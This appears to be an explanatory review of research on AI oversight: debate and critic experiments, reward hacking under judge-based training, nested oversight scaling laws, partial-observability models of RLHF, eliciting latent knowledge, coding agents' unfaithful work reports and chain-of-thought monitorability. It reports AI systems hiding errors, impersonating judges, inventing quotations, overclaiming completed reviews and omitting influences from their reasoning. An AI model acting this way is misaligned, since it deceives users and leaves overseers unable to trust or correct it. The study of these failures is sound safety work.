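Combining several people's judgements looked more promising. When the researchers grouped the participants' answers and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.06% before the debate to 62.50% after it. With votes weighted by each person's stated confidence, it rose from 45.83% to 65.28% (p = .028 in both cases). These figures reuse the same participants' answers, so they do not independently confirm that debate works. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 62.99% before people talked to one another and 62.20% afterwards.

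Confidence alone also helped predict accuracy. Judgements that people made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgements. An overseer could act on these judgements and send the rest for further checking, but people were this confident in only 27.6% of their judgements.

The questions were hard because participants lacked facts they could have looked up, which is closer to an information asymmetry than to a capability asymmetry. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the task needed little multi-step reasoning and that no specialist had verified their statements. The experiment does not show how people would judge a debate about a proof or a large program that they could not follow.

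### When a critic helps a model judge

AI judges gained less from the same debates, and some did worse. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, which was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, which would explain why they gained little. This would not explain Gemma's drop, but the researchers point out that weak models are also worse at evaluating what debaters tell them.

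Elasky and colleagues investigated when a critic is useful. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only the proposer's defence. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, and the judge could see each problem and solution in full.

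Plain accuracy can be misleading in a test like this. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 80% of the time but catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores. Each score combines how often the judge is right when she uses that label with the share of solutions of that kind she identifies. The judge who approves everything would score about 0.89 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, for an average of 0.44.

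The researchers tested five pairs of models. For three of them, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, though one of these gains fell to about 7 points with simpler instructions. The other two pairs showed no effect. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Their false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points, or about one or two fewer approvals for every 20 wrong solutions.

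In the successful pairs, the critics were better than their judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had seen a critic's claims, tending to summarise the disagreement without testing which side was right. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the study's results don't show which one matters more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, which may partly explain their success.

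If the second condition also holds for people, a capable critic would do little to help an overseer who accepts its objections without checking them. Automation bias would then undermine critique as well as ordinary review.

A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the invoice example, the judge needs many rounds to locate the error, but a critic of a computer program can often point to an error at once by naming an input on which the program fails. Where such evidence exists, critique may provide most of the benefit of debate in fewer rounds.

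Jiang and colleagues doubt that the advisers should be opponents. In their method, disagreement resolution, two models that have given different answers look for the source of their disagreement. Each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and decides. The test used 620 expert-level questions on which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The study's main result is that judges were correct 62.1% of the time on average, 12.9 points more than the 49.2% they reached after a debate in which neither model could change its answer.

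Other comparisons make the result less impressive. Judges who read separate arguments from two advisers who did not interact scored 57.0%. For one of the two pairs of advisers, this arrangement did better than disagreement resolution (59.3% against 56.5%). Always choosing the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time.

The judge also contributed very little. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. The method thus replaces the judge's assessment with the advisers' consensus and assumes that the advisers are honest. Jiang and colleagues accept this assumption and warn that the two advisers can agree on a wrong answer. The assumption makes the method much less useful to an overseer who wants to find out whether her advisers are honest.

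### What happens when training rewards winning

The models in these tests had not been trained with the judges they faced. Developers would like to use a judge's verdicts as a training signal, but a familiar objection to debate is that models can exploit judges. A model rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to say whatever convinces her, just as training on human ratings can favour answers that only look right.

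In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this by training a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker judge model that did not change during training. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, so six votes earned 0.75. In the debate version, a critic received the remaining 0.25. The same model learned to play both solver and critic. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

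Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits scoring errors to earn reward instead of doing the task better. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

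With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept tracking correctness for much longer. The solver's best accuracy on problems it had not trained on was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% in the run that used the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the small gap between the last two. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. On tasks without known answers, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they do not know when to stop training.

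The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way. They also describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

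A further experiment weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began inventing quotations and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training, where critics learn to bluff, than they did in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

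The researchers also rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so. Evidently, the critic could know the correct verdict and still struggle to convince this judge of it, which weakens the idea that honest debaters have a natural advantage.

The study partly answers the objection, since a critic under a word limit delayed reward hacking considerably. But the test was fairly easy, because the judge could solve 66.7% of the unseen problems by itself, only eight points below the trained solver's best result, and every problem had a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder for a judge to detect on subjective tasks.

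### Shared errors

A critic or a second judge helps only if it notices something the first judge missed. Suppose each judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three judges accepts it 10.4% of the time, and a majority of seven 3.3%. If all the judges make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20% however many there are. AI models often learn from similar data, and copies of a single model are even more alike, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

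Carro and colleagues ran panels of AI judges and instructed some members to hold a false general belief. When every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, voting preserved the majority's mistake, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably help. Discussion did not solve the problem either. In panels of three, judges who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. When the researchers required a consensus, accuracy fell from 48.96% to 44.04%.

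The usual response to shared errors is to mix different judges. In panels of seven drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.26% to 64.29%, while in panels of identical models accuracy fell slightly. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different persona, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models. The researchers planted the false beliefs, so the experiment shows how shared errors affect a panel but not how often different models share errors in practice.

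Experiments on debate can easily miss the problem of both advisers making the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one adviser was right. An overseer can't select her cases that way, and when both advisers make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to alert her. The Bun rewrite was open to a similar problem because copies of Claude reviewed one another's code, and even when told to find faults, they may miss those the model tends to overlook. The test suite was a more independent check, since it compared the program's behaviour with expected results whichever model had written the code.

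### Chains of overseers

The case for nested oversight is that several small steps should be safer than one large one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out when this is true. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary who tries to get past her, and they give each player an Elo rating, the system chess players use. If the overseer's rating in the game is E_G and the adversary's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

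1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A player who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or 9.1%.

A model's rating in one of these games differs from its general rating, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They assume that the game rating stays flat while a model is too weak to play properly, rises in a straight line with general ability, then flattens once the model plays as well as possible. Overseers and adversaries have separate lines, whose heights show who has the advantage when both sides are equally capable and whose slopes show who gains more as models improve.

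Nested oversight succeeds only if every step does, so its overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step. As an illustration, suppose the target system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the steps are equal, and one point of general rating is worth one point in the game for both sides. The "300-point advantage" means that the overseer would be 300 points ahead of an equally capable adversary.

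| Steps | Success with no advantage | Success with a 300-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 400 points | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 steps of 200 points | 5.8% | 41% |
| 3 steps of 133 points | 3.2% | 38% |
| 4 steps of 100 points | 1.7% | 33% |

Without an advantage, the overseer will probably lose to any system stronger than she is, so each step has less than a 50% chance of success. Splitting the gap makes each step easier, but never by enough to offset having to win more of them. If the gap is 400 points and x is 10^(200/400), one large step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + x²), and two half-sized steps both succeed with probability 1/(1 + x)², or 1/(1 + 2x + x²). The second probability is smaller because of the extra 2x, which is positive for a gap of any size.

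With a 300-point advantage, an overseer who crosses a 400-point gap in one step is still 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. If she splits the gap into two 200-point steps, she is 100 points ahead in each and wins each 64% of the time, so she wins both 41% of the time. Each added step brings another chance of failure, because she loses 15% of the time even to an equally capable adversary. Here, using more than two steps lowers her overall chance of winning.

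Engels and colleagues measured how the performance of overseers and adversaries changed with general ability, using models available in early 2025 and four games called Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames. In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the adversaries. More capable judges did better on most of the question sets, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Overseers also gained more than adversaries from general ability in Mafia and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, overseers began with an advantage, but adversaries improved faster as general ability increased.

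From these lines, the researchers estimated how often nested oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap, using the best number of steps for each game. They got 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random. It is higher than the others mostly because of how the games are scored, since random play almost never wins the other three.

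These estimates also extend beyond the data. The strongest model tested was only 274 points above the weakest, so any 400-point gap includes ability levels the researchers never observed. In an online summary with almost the same title, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they write that success falls to almost zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, but in the paper, success in Debate levels off near 50%.

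The games are simplified, and the adversaries were ordinary models playing that role. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may be false. A system that deceives its overseer at one step becomes the trusted overseer at the next, where it could approve a stronger system it should reject. The people at the start of the chain would see every step reported as a success.

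## Judging from partial information

In a chain of overseers, the people at the start know the later steps only from reports. Most people who delegate work to AI agents are in a similar position, because they read a log or a closing message without seeing the work itself. If developers train a system on these people's judgements, mistakes caused by the missing evidence become part of what it learns.

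### What ratings teach when the rater sees only a log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what RLHF teaches when raters can observe only part of what happens. In one example, an agent installs software for a user, who reads its log afterwards. The agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. It can write the installation command so that error messages are discarded. The log will then show a successful CUDA installation but no trace of a failed one.

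Let s be everything that happens in one run of the agent. The true return G(s) is the total value of that run to the user. She sees only an observation O(s), here the log, and different runs can produce the same log. She therefore forms a belief B, which assigns a probability to each run that could have produced it. Her estimate of the run's value is the average of G over those runs, weighted by their probabilities, which Lang and colleagues write as (B·G)(O(s)).

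When the user compares two logs, the model assumes that she tends to prefer the one with the higher estimate, and does so more reliably as the difference grows. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as judgements about the runs themselves. Given enough comparisons, it learns

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)),

apart from a constant that does not affect which run scores higher. The developers want to teach the agent G, but they teach it how good a run looks to someone with this log and this belief.

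In the example, installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA costs 5 points, and hiding the failure costs a further r points, because the user would rather know about it. Suppose that r is 1 and that half of all attempts succeed. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth −5. A user who finds these equally likely values the run at −2. If she can see the error, she values it at −4. A hidden failure therefore looks two points better than an open one, although it is one point worse. Averaging over successes and failures gives these values:

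| What the agent does | True value | Value the ratings teach |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and leaves errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Leaving errors visible is best for the user, but her ratings teach the agent to hide them.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each run. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs falls short of G. Each error is zero otherwise. The errors of a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, are the averages of these errors over the runs that the policy produces.

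A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the rater. Hiding errors fits this definition. When CUDA fails and the error is hidden, the user values the run at −2 although it is worth −5, so she overestimates it by 3 points. This happens in half the runs, so the average overestimation is 1.5, compared with zero when errors stay visible. The definition does not require intent on the agent's part.

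A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but produces less real value. The agent gives up some of that value to correct an unfavourable impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting on it. The supervisor learns more about the work, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

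Partial observability can lead RLHF to select a policy that is best according to G_obs but not according to G. The paper's main theorem is that such a policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best according to G but not according to G_obs. The theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same log, that the rater behaves as the model describes, and that the training process has unlimited comparisons.

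The proof uses the fact that, for any run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs minus G, because at least one of the two errors is always zero. The same holds for a policy's averages. The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the truly best one and is worth less, so it has a larger gap between appearance and value. This requires either more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy has. If there is more overestimation, the selected policy shows deceptive inflation, since it also looks better. If there is less underestimation, it shows overjustification, since it is also worth less.

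The theorem classifies failures but does not predict how common or serious they are. If the same policy is best by both measures, nothing goes wrong. The problem also disappears if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it. For example, she would know that this agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, so if a log did not mention CUDA, she would infer that the attempt had failed.

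### How suspicious the user should be

A more suspicious user removes the incentive to hide errors only if her suspicion is high enough. If she gives probability p to a hidden failure when the log does not mention CUDA, she values the run at 1 − p(5 + r), while a visible failure is worth −4. She therefore rates a hidden failure above a visible one whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). With r at 1, this threshold is 83%. Even a user who is 80% sure that the agent is concealing a failure teaches it to conceal failures, because she values the run at −3.8 rather than −4. If she minds concealment more, so that r is 5, the threshold falls to 50%.

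Above the threshold, her ratings teach the agent to try CUDA and leave errors visible. That is the best policy if attempts succeed more than a third of the time. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, because an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But a user with 90% suspicion gives a value of −4.4 to the log of an agent that stops. The result is overjustification, in which her ratings favour an open attempt that will probably fail, because it at least proves that the agent is hiding nothing.

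When attempts sometimes succeed, but less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion teaches the agent to stop. Trying CUDA and hiding errors always looks better on average than stopping, because a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping and a successful one leaves a better log.

In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log shows an error if NumPy fails but nothing if it succeeds. The agent can instead ask for a detailed log, which the user finds a nuisance. The formulas that Lang and colleagues give imply that NumPy is worth 5 points and a failed attempt costs 1. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed and that reading a detailed log of a success costs the user 1 point. Counting from the point at which Python is in place, the values are:

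| What the agent does | True value | Value taught at 90% trust | Value taught at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries NumPy with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Tries NumPy with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Trust here means the probability the user gives to a quiet success when the log does not mention NumPy. If it is below 30%, her ratings train the agent to produce detailed logs she does not want, and if it is above 30%, they train it to skip NumPy and let her assume it is there. The best policy, trying NumPy with the default log, does not get the highest ratings at any level of trust, because skipping NumPy leaves the same log as a quiet success and avoids the risk of a visible error.

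Lang and colleagues also ran RLHF on simulated users. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts, and in the NumPy example it did so in all but four of the settings they tried. Changing how suspicious the user is therefore often replaces one failure with another. It is better to give her a log in which different outcomes look different, such as one that always records whether an installation succeeded and that the agent cannot suppress.

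### Correcting for what the rater cannot see

Developers could also keep the poor log and correct for it. If they knew the user's belief B, they could try to infer her values from her choices. But even with a correct model of her belief, they can be unable to determine those values.

A successful installation of CUDA produces the same log whether or not the agent has switched off error messages. Suppose the user values both cases at 11 points and thinks them equally likely when she sees this log. Her choices depend only on the average of the two values, so they would be exactly the same if she valued a normal success at 1 and a success with error messages off at 21. If training settles on 1 and 21, the agent will learn to switch off error messages, and more comparisons of the same kind cannot correct this.

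Lang and colleagues prove that the user's choices determine G except for a constant and what they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of changes to G that meet two conditions. First, the change must average to zero, under her belief, for every possible log. In the example, taking 10 points from one kind of success and adding 10 to the other meets this condition. Second, the change must be consistent with fixed rewards for each situation the agent passes through. In symbols, the ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ adds up the rewards for individual situations to give the return of a run.

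Requiring fixed rewards can remove the ambiguity entirely. In the NumPy example, stopping and succeeding quietly produce the same log, so the user's choices again reveal only an average of their values. But every situation an agent passes through when it stops also occurs in other runs, and the logs of those runs determine the value of stopping. The value of a quiet success then follows from that value and the average.

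In a small test with simulated users, Lang and colleagues gave the training process the correct belief in four settings where ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong policy, two from the NumPy example and two from the CUDA example. The correction produced the best policy in both NumPy settings, which their theory explains, and in one CUDA setting. In the other CUDA setting, the agent still hid errors. The theory predicts remaining ambiguity in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck.

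Outside a simulation, nobody can give the training process a person's exact beliefs, which vary between people. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values, but their proof covers only cases without ambiguity. They also suggest letting the rater ask the system what happened, which would help if the system answered honestly.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

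Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how developers could train a system to answer honestly about things the developers cannot see. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the cameras would show under a given plan, and it searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to the owners. Some of those plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and feed the cameras a picture of a diamond, so the footage looks just as good. To predict the footage accurately, the system may have to work out what happens to the diamond itself. It would then have latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that does not show in its normal output.

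The developers could train a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They want an honest reporter, which states what the system has worked out. But training could also produce what Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and answers with that. If a thief has taken the diamond but the footage still shows it in place, the honest reporter answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

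Developers can grade answers only when they can find out the truth. In those cases, a well-informed person's belief is true, so the honest reporter and the simulator, which predicts what people would believe, both score perfectly. Harder training cases do not separate the two as long as the developers can still get the answers right, because a good simulator will predict their correct answers. If a case fools the developers, they mark the honest reporter wrong and the simulator right. Better cameras or physical inspections would catch more tampering, but the simulator could learn to predict what people would believe with that evidence too.

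In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into theorems. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. They also replace the human simulator with an evaluation simulator, since the grader need not be a person. If the grader makes mistakes during training in a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that earns the highest possible score in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. If the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

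This last result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applies to training that does not favour any one of the agents that perform equally well on the training cases, and it shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. Real training methods do favour some solutions, such as simpler ones. The theorem does not address the central question, which is whether these methods favour looking up an answer over predicting a person's belief. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both. Honesty could be harder to achieve, or even to define, if a system's concepts had no human equivalent.

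An AI can have latent knowledge even when its overseer has the same information. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human operator. Both have the same data, but only the drone's system can work out the shapes of nearby objects from them. Another sensor might not help the operator, but an honest answer from the system about those shapes would.

The theorem might not apply if developers use more than the agent's answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, for example, describes an early test in which researchers recovered correct answers from the internal states of models trained to answer wrongly.

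### When hiding information helps the user

In the examples so far, the agent hides information because its training rewards something other than what people want. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an AI assistant that fully shared the user's goals would ever hide information. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. In their version, each may see only part of the situation, and the assistant can affect what the human sees.

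An assistant that shares the user's goal is often more open. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine that keeps no log, and the attempt succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so she doesn't run it and scores zero. If the assistant turns on logging first, she runs the experiment only after a successful install and gains half a point on average. The assistant's best policy is therefore to reveal its errors. An agent trained on ratings might hide the same errors, because its reward depends on how its work looks rather than on what the user does next.

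An AI assistant sometimes does best by interfering with what the human observes. Emmons and colleagues define this as choosing an action that gives the human less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. Suppose a user is choosing from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. If it cannot send her a message, it should remove the incompatible versions from the list. A user who knows the assistant follows this rule learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send messages freely, at least one optimal policy involves no such interference. They add that real messages take time to read and that people can misunderstand them.

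In a more troubling example, a user must choose between two machines for a computing job. Both suit ordinary processors, but the assistant makes one appear to suit graphics processors. It learns a preference from her choice, which it can use when it chooses machines for her later. The false impression serves her goals, but the assistant would not need to create it if she could tell it what she prefers.

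Interference can also help when people make mistakes. In one example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth 1 or 7 points, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth nothing. A full manual page gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose the better option more reliably when more is at stake. With one natural choice of numbers, a user who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 points and picks it 98% of the time. A user who reads the manual picks it 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 points but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. On average, the user gets 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. This small difference comes entirely from her carelessness when she knows the stakes are low, since the calculation ignores the manual's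 length.

An overseer who discovers that an assistant has filtered her information cannot tell from this whether it is helping her or working against her, because a helpful filter and a self-serving one can produce the same list. To tell them apart, she needs to know the rule behind the filter or see an unfiltered record.

### What agents report about their own work

All these models greatly simplify how people behave. Lang and colleagues assume that raters weigh every possible run and estimate its value, which nobody does in a complex case. They consider this assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. That seems plausible, but they have not proved it, and a rater's different mistakes could sometimes cancel out.

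Their model also assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, so the agent cannot write her an account of its work. This limitation matters a great deal in practice, because real agents write such accounts and many users read little else.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the record of what the agent had done before each report. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 57 contained three or more such claims. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, so the figure depends partly on their view of what counts as support.

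In a separate set of 339 claims that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Often the agent had done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the developer's request was unfinished. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version. In both cases, a user who looked for signs of activity would have found them.

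In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to look for security flaws in a billing service. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent, yet agents left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unread files.

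Across the whole test, agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409, so fewer than half of the claims of completeness were true, even if all 366 complete reviews were reported as complete. Agents that made false claims missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. When its review was incomplete, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed completeness 59% of the time and admitted the gap the rest of the time. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed completeness in 10% of its incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 66%.

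Other evidence supports this, though its percentages are not comparable. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 679 user accounts of failures, 10.3% of its collection, as cases in which an agent misrepresented its actions. People rarely write about tasks that went well, so this percentage does not show how often agents do this across all tasks. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reviews work on agents that carry out research, including a 2025 evaluation that found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases it inspected.

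None of these studies shows that training on ratings caused the false reports. An agent may also report falsely because it lost track of its work or drew an unchecked conclusion. More direct evidence for the mechanism includes a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. Yang and colleagues also describe a model that learned to predict how software tools would respond to an agent. It began adding assurances of success, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

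### Whether fuller logs and direct questions help

Both studies of coding agents caught false reports by comparing them with a full record, so such records help. But someone has to search the records, and Yang and colleagues found that the search method makes a large difference. They gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the full records and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It missed 40% of them. Given the same information, a version with instructions based on the kinds of false claim the researchers had identified missed 13% and raised fewer false alarms.

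A full record can also lack information that an overseer needs. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that agents had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. For 56 of these, about one in seven, the record did not contain enough to establish exactly what was wrong. Their test of the checker left out claims for which the record was inconclusive, so the 13% does not cover the cases in which an overseer has the least evidence.

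Who controls the record also matters. Smyth and colleagues captured every command and result outside the agent's own account. A log that the agent can suppress, like the one in the CUDA example, gives much weaker protection. If developers rewarded agents for reports that an automatic checker accepted, the checker would play the role of the human rater in Lang and colleagues' model. Agents could then learn to produce work that looked good in the parts the checker saw.

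The evidence for direct questions is less encouraging. Smyth and colleagues asked each agent to explain how it had chosen what to review, but most incomplete reviews were still misleading. The researchers did not run the same tasks without this request, so it may have helped somewhat. The agents had the record of their own commands when they wrote their reports, so missing information does not explain these failures.

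Agents sometimes correct themselves when a user challenges a claim. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14. The user asked how that could be, and the agent listed the files again and found 10. In another, an agent claimed to have repaired a database, but it found the fault in its own code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The success rate of such challenges is unknown because the researchers selected cases in which the agent had conceded.

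In both cases, the user had noticed something wrong, and her challenge made the agent check again. This differs from eliciting latent knowledge, since the agent may not have known the right answer until it looked. Such a challenge is useful when a new check can settle the matter, but the user needs some reason to doubt the report. In the cases Yang and colleagues could follow to the end, resolving the problem took a median of three more user messages and about six minutes of the agent's time.

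## Reading an AI system's reasoning and internal states

An overseer who doubts an agent's report can try to examine the reasoning behind it. Developers can record all of a language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text). They can also change any of these numbers and run the model again, which nobody can do with a human brain. But they cannot say what most of the numbers mean.

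A model cannot observe a person's brain, but it has learned a great deal about how people think from what they have written. People now try to learn about models through words too, by reading the reasoning a model writes out, translating its activations into words, and questioning it about its own states.

### What a chain of thought can leave out

A chain of thought is faithful if it gives the reasoning that actually led to the answer, and legible if a person can read and follow it. Suppose a model recommends a restaurant because an advertisement in its search results praised the place. If its chain of thought were a clear paragraph that discussed only the menu, it would be legible but unfaithful. It would be faithful but illegible if it recorded the advertisement's influence in a shorthand that people couldn't read.

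Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes, because they don't know the model's real reasoning and so can't compare the text with it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them. If a model gives the same answer after researchers corrupt a step, the answer probably did not depend on that step.

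Another test, which Anthropic used on reasoning models in 2025, checks whether a model's chain of thought mentions a hint that appears to have changed its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question preceded by a statement that a Stanford professor favours one of the other options. The researchers keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer, since the hint presumably caused the switch, and count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint. If the model switches in 30 of 200 cases and its chain of thought mentions the professor in 12 of those 30, the score is 40%.

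The score is less exact than it looks. A model that often changes its answer will sometimes land on the hinted one by chance, in which case there is no influence to report. A chain of thought can also mention a hint that made no difference. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might prompt a model to re-examine an option, and the text might then give the considerations that settled the matter. Even so, a text that never mentions the professor leaves out something an overseer would want to know.

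Results also vary with the task, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model is. One study reviewed in *Lie to Me* found that models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than other models, but it tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions.

### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

An overseer does not need a complete account of a model's reasoning if the text contains enough to reveal misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can infer particular facts about a system's behaviour from what it observes. A model's reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits the factor that matters.

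OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial fall in monitors' scores for the model the company released in September. In each test, Astra did a task and a monitor answered a question about it, such as whether a planted hint had changed the answer or whether Astra had cheated in its code. Some monitors saw only the chain of thought, some saw only the actions and outputs, and some saw everything. The score, g-mean², is the share of bad cases caught multiplied by the share of good cases cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

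Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse too. Those that saw only actions did better, although OpenAI attributes some of that gain to flaws in the tests. The decline was mainly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, more often almost empty, and more likely to omit the evidence a monitor needed. The gap mostly closed for longer chains, but not in a test on health questions or one on destructive actions. In those two tests, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason.

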